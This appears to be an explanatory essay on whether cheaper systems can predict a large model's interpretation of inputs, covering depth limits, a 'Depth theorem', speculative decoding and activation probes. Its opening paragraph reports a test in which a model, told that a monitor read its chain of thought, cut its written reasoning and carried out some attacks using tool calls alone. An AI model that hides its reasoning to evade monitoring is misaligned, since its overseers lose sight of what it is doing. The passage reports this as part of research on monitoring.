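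More tasks will fall into that group as silent ability grows. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks contained only tool calls, with no written reasoning. Those attacks still left a readable record, because each call and its result appeared as text that the next step could use. A monitor that could see both the actions and the reasoning caught all of them.

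## What a cheaper system can predict about a model's interpretation

OpenAI's monitors read what Astra had already written or done. A company may also want to know beforehand how a model will interpret a message, for instance to decide whether a cheaper model could handle it. The model interprets an input and acts on that interpretation. A predictor gets the same input and has to predict the interpretation before the model acts, using less computation than the model.

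The predictor should output the model's interpretation, even when that interpretation is wrong. If a model decodes "fgnl" as "star" instead of "stay", the correct prediction is "star".

### Which inputs, and what kind of saving

Suppose one message in a hundred contains a cipher, and a low-compute predictor interprets plain text perfectly but can't decode anything. It is right about 99% of all messages but wrong about every message that contains a cipher. Whether such a predictor is good enough therefore depends on which inputs people send, and on whether it has to work for all of them or only most.

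A predictor can also save computation by having narrower layers or fewer layers. As a rule, a layer's number of weights is about 12 times the square of its width, so a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion weights in its layers. Cutting the width to 2,048 leaves 4 billion weights and all 80 layers. Keeping the width and cutting the model to 10 layers leaves 8 billion. The narrow network takes about half as much computation as the short one but has eight times as many layers in sequence.

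Only the short network has lost serial depth. Real small models are usually both narrower and shallower than large ones, but they lose more width than depth. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has 1/27 of the weights of Gemma 3 27B but well over a third of its depth. When a small model misreads something, missing knowledge or skill is often a more likely cause than too few layers.

But extra width can't always make up for missing depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. An ordinary computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, but low-depth circuits can't if widely believed conjectures are true.

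A model may also respond differently to the same input on different runs. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four open reasoning models and looked at six kinds of behavior, such as refusing a request or taking a user's side in a dispute. Depending on the model and the behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behavior in some responses but not in others. Some of this variation may come from choices the models made after interpreting the prompt the same way each time.

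When a model's interpretation of an input varies randomly between runs, no predictor can be right every time. If the model takes one reading 70% of the time and another 30%, the best strategy is to always predict the more common one, which is right 70% of the time. A second run of the model matches the first only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A tester should therefore run the model many times on each input and compare predictions with the whole distribution of results.

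### The Depth theorem

He and colleagues prove a limit on predictors of fixed depth, which they call the Depth theorem. It concerns a shallow imitator, which is a circuit of fixed depth that gets a question and tries to write the chain of thought that a model would write. Both may write different chains on different runs, so the theorem compares probability distributions, using the total variation distance

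TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over all sets of chains. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no chain could come from both. If η is the average distance over all questions, the theorem states that

η ≥ model's accuracy − ceiling,

where the ceiling is, as before, the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on the task.

To prove this, suppose the imitator writes a chain, and the model reads it and answers in one more pass. Replacing the model's own chain with the imitator's lowers the chance of a right answer by at most the distance between the two distributions, so the new accuracy is at least the model's original accuracy minus η. But the imitator and the final pass together form a shallow circuit, so the new accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

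Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right with its chain, and the ceiling is 20%. Then η is at least 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Samples from two distributions at distance η coincide with probability at most 1 − η, so the imitator reproduces the model's chain in at most 25% of attempts on average. For a model that is always right on long lists of A₅ permutations, the distance is at least about 59/60.

The theorem is about chains, but the same numbers limit how often a shallow predictor can predict the model's answer. Suppose it does so in a share *a* of cases. Since the model is wrong in 5% of cases, the prediction must match the correct answer in at least *a* − 0.05 of cases. The ceiling on correct answers is 0.20, so *a* can be at most 0.25.

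The easy parts of a chain don't help an imitator. He et al. show that if some of the text follows from the rest by a shallow computation, such as restating an earlier line, the bound applies only to the remaining text.

Several common situations fall outside the theorem:

- **Short inputs.** The low ceilings that theorists can prove apply only to sufficiently long inputs. On a question with four lookups, a network with 20 layers may have a ceiling near 100%.
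- **Tasks with a high ceiling.** If the ceiling is 94% and the model's accuracy is 95%, the distance need only be 0.01. He and colleagues put the intended uses of Jev, a model that answers in a single pass, in this group. They include sorting messages into categories and extracting information from text.
- **Predictors that write their own chains.** If the predictor's chain can grow with the input, the predictor is no longer shallow. A small model that writes out every running product can follow the same procedure as a large one.

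Nobody has calculated a ceiling for working out what an ordinary email means. The theorem shows that a predictor of fixed depth cannot predict some interpretations, but it doesn't show how common those interpretations are.

### How small gaps grow

A smaller model can be much less accurate than a larger one even on chains far too short for the theorem to matter. This happens, for example, if the larger model gets each step right 95% of the time and the smaller one 70%, with independent errors that neither corrects.

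| Steps in order | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Smaller model | 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

The gap grows from 25 points after one step to 57 after four, because each step multiplies the smaller model's disadvantage by the same factor. If the two models' errors are unrelated, both interpret a four-step input correctly only about 20% of the time (0.81 × 0.24). They would agree more often only if they tended to make the same mistakes.

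Writing out the steps helps the smaller model if it can do each one but can't combine them silently. If it gets each step right 98% of the time when the previous result is in the text, it gets four steps right 92% of the time, which is better than the larger model's 81% when it works silently. Writing out the steps helps much less if the smaller model hasn't learned one of the facts or can't find the rule of a cipher.

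But a smaller model that writes out its reasoning can also be too accurate to predict a larger model that doesn't, because a good predictor has to reproduce the larger model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 91.1% of grade-school word problems with a chain of thought, while Qwen-2.5-32B solved 39.9% without one. Even if the smaller model solved every problem the larger one did, and all its wrong answers matched the larger one's, the two would agree on only 49% of the problems.

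*R2R* (Fu, Ge et al., 2025) measured how small differences accumulate between two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The smaller model predicted each of 7.6 million tokens that the larger one had written, given the text before it. Its predictions differed from the larger model's tokens only 11% of the time, and many of those differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". Another language model judged that the smaller model's predictions would have changed the meaning or logic of the sentence for 4.9% of all tokens.

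| Type of question | Different token | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Questions and answers | 20.2% | 9.7% |

Yet when the two models worked separately, they gave different final answers to 45% of AIME questions. When the smaller model made mistakes in the token-by-token comparison, it continued from the larger model's text, but when it worked alone, it had to continue from them.

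The formula for independent errors predicts an even larger difference. At a rate of 2.8% per token, only about 6% of 100-token passages would contain no change of meaning, and these models often write thousands of tokens. The smaller model must therefore often recover from these changes or reach the same answer in a different way.

### Speculative decoding

Companies already use cheap prediction to make large models faster. In speculative decoding, a small drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the drafter gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the large model accepts it with probability

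min(1, p/q).

After the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for the rejected token in a way that leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. A poor drafter therefore only slows generation.

The average chance that the large model accepts a drafter's token is the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, which equals 1 − TV(p, q). The acceptance rate thus measures the same distance as the Depth theorem, but one token at a time. For example, if the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% while the drafter gives each 50%, the large model accepts 80% of the drafter's tokens.

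Researchers usually report the average number of tokens produced per check. If the drafter proposes three tokens, with acceptance rates a₁, a₂ and a₃ given that the large model accepted the ones before, the average is

1 + a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃.

The 1 is the token that the large model supplies itself. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average for drafts of three tokens, so it lies between 1 and 4. Both models always chose their most likely token.

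| Type of text | Llama 3.3 70B, 1B drafter | Qwen3 235B, 0.6B drafter | DeepSeek-R1, own head | Qwen3-Next, own head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.72 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.34 |
| Math | 2.43 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 3.13 |
| Questions and answers | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 2.71 |
| Writing | 2.45 | 2.19 | 2.33 | 2.46 |
| Roleplay | 2.14 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.09 |

If the three rates are equal, the 0.6B drafter matched Qwen3 235B on about 72% of tokens in coding and 52% in roleplay, with less than 0.3% as many weights. The last two columns are weaker evidence about independent predictors because they cover draft heads. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) explains that a draft head consists of one or a few extra layers that read the large model's internal state. It takes little compute to run, but it relies on much of the computation the large model has already done.

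Acceptance was lowest for roleplay, where many continuations are reasonable, rather than for math. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, found a similar pattern with six types of drafter for two Qwen3 models. They ranked ten benchmarks by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the large model is about its next token. With Qwen3-8B checking up to 16 tokens at a time, each check yielded an average of 5.4 to 6.4 tokens on the five most predictable benchmarks and 3.3 to 3.7 on the other five, depending on the family of drafter. The large model tended to reject tokens at positions where it was uncertain.

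Many rejections therefore occur because several wordings are acceptable, not because the drafter was unable to do a step. A system that predicts the meaning of a reply instead of its exact words could ignore these rejections.

*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) found nearly the reverse order. With a 1.1B drafter for a 7B version of Llama 2, average acceptance rates were 0.565 in chat and 0.518 in math. The chance that the large model would accept three tokens in a row was 18% in chat and 14% in math. Entropy was only weakly related to acceptance. The study tested a single pair of old models, and its averages include the drafter's second and third choices, so SPEED-Bench is better evidence about current systems. It is still plausible, as Abdellatif argues, that acceptance was lower in math because the larger model puts most of its probability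 on a few correct numbers and the drafter's arithmetic isn't good enough to find them.

The most relevant rejections for hidden inputs are those where the large model is confident and the drafter is wrong, because the large model has probably recalled or computed something that the drafter did not. A tester could count these cases separately instead of relying on the overall acceptance rate.

This fits the view that most ordinary text needs little serial work. A request to translate a paragraph or fix a spelling mistake is explicit, and a small model can usually identify the task. But acceptance rates overstate how easy prediction is from the input alone, because the drafter also has everything the large model has written so far, including the results of earlier steps. If the large model has written "the word is stay", the drafter can continue without decoding anything.

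Acceptance rates also give every token equal weight. In a 200-token reply to a coded message, a drafter could match 199 tokens and miss only the decoded word. Its acceptance rate would be 99.5% even though it failed to predict the interpretation.

Zhou and colleagues' results include a small example of what happens when a predictor can't see an earlier step. Some drafters propose a block of tokens at once, without seeing which tokens they chose for earlier positions. For these drafters, acceptance was 38 to 43 points lower when the previous token was not the large model's first choice. For drafters that took earlier choices into account, the drop was only 8 or 9 points.

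### Comparing the predictors

A company could use a smaller model, with or without a chain of thought, or train a small network to read the large model's activations (its internal vectors). It could also run the large model once in advance.

| Predictor | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no chain | one pass of the smaller model | chains of steps it can't follow silently |
| Smaller model with a chain | one small pass for every token written | missing facts, and errors that only the large model makes |
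| Reader of the large model's activations | the large model's pass over the prompt, plus a small calculation | anything the model works out later |
| Run of the large model | everything the model does, including its chain | another run may turn out differently |

A smaller model can use more computation than a larger one if it writes a chain of reasoning. If the 64-billion-weight and 4-billion-weight networks from the earlier example each use every weight once per token, the large one does about 3,200 billion multiplications to read a 50-token message and answer immediately. The small one does about 4,200 billion to read the same message and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The small one would also take longer, probably by a wide margin, because it has to write those tokens one after another, while the large one reads the whole message in parallel.

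He and colleagues point out that a one-pass system can check a chain of written steps if each step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps. For example, it can check a hundred running products at the same time, although it couldn't have produced them in one pass. If the chain leaves out a stretch of serial work, the checker would have to redo that work.

A network that reads a large model's activations can use what that model has already computed, so its own lack of depth matters less. Kortukov and colleagues trained simple probes on middle-layer activations from their four models, taken at the end of each sentence of reasoning or answer. The probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting which of two behaviors was more likely to follow, and exceeded 70% in 20 of 24 combinations of model and behavior.

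Those predictions were made after the model had started writing, so the text often already contained part of the decision. Small changes in wording could still have a large effect. In one example, a model had a 70% chance of complying with a request when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", but a 40% chance when it began with "Alright, so I need to". A prediction made from the prompt alone can't take the opening into account, because the model hasn't written it yet.

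He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, used Qwen3.5-9B's activations on a prompt to predict its average activations over the answer, before it produced the first answer token. They trained on 500,000 chat prompts with four sampled answers each, and accuracy was still improving at that size. The forecasts also helped predict several types of behavior, including deception. In all four groups of behaviors, predictions based on the best forecasts were more accurate than predictions made directly from the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small.

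Qwen2.5-7B's activations on the prompt could forecast the answers of both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B almost as accurately as those models' own activations. This suggests that much of what determines an ordinary answer is information that any competent model extracts from the prompt, which supports the case for predicting answers with less compute. The compute saved here was modest because the models are similar in size. The forecasts might also miss the difference between "stay" and "star", since an average over a whole answer probably reflects its topic and style more than any single word.

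One could also run the large model but stop its reasoning early. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) had a model draft its answer from part of its chain of thought while it went on reasoning, then check the draft against the complete chain. This cut total response time by up to 24.1%, but it did not save computation, since the model drafts and reasons at once. Later drafts often overlapped more with the final answer, while drafts made after only a small part of the reasoning could diverge from it, so the researchers recommend waiting until a substantial share of the chain is complete. Using a partial chain as a predictor would therefore save only the rest of the reasoning.

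A small predictor can handle some inputs and leave the rest to a larger model, if it's possible to detect which inputs need it. Fu and colleagues trained a network with 56 million weights to choose, for each token, whether to use the 32B model instead of the 1.5B one. The network relied partly on the smaller model's uncertainty, which was on average 3.8 times as high at tokens that changed the meaning as at other tokens. The combined system used the larger model for 12.9% of tokens and was 4.6 times as accurate as the smaller model alone. Uncertainty may be a less reliable warning for hidden inputs, because a small model that misses a step can assign high probability to the wrong interpretation.

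None of these experiments varied the number of silent steps an interpretation required. A tester could do this with the random rings of words used to measure lookups. The large model would answer each question 20 times without a chain of thought, to show how often it gives each word. Each predictor would then try to predict the large model's most common answer, on hundreds of rings for each number of lookups. A predictor that has learned how the large model behaves should also predict its answers better than chance on questions the large model usually gets wrong.
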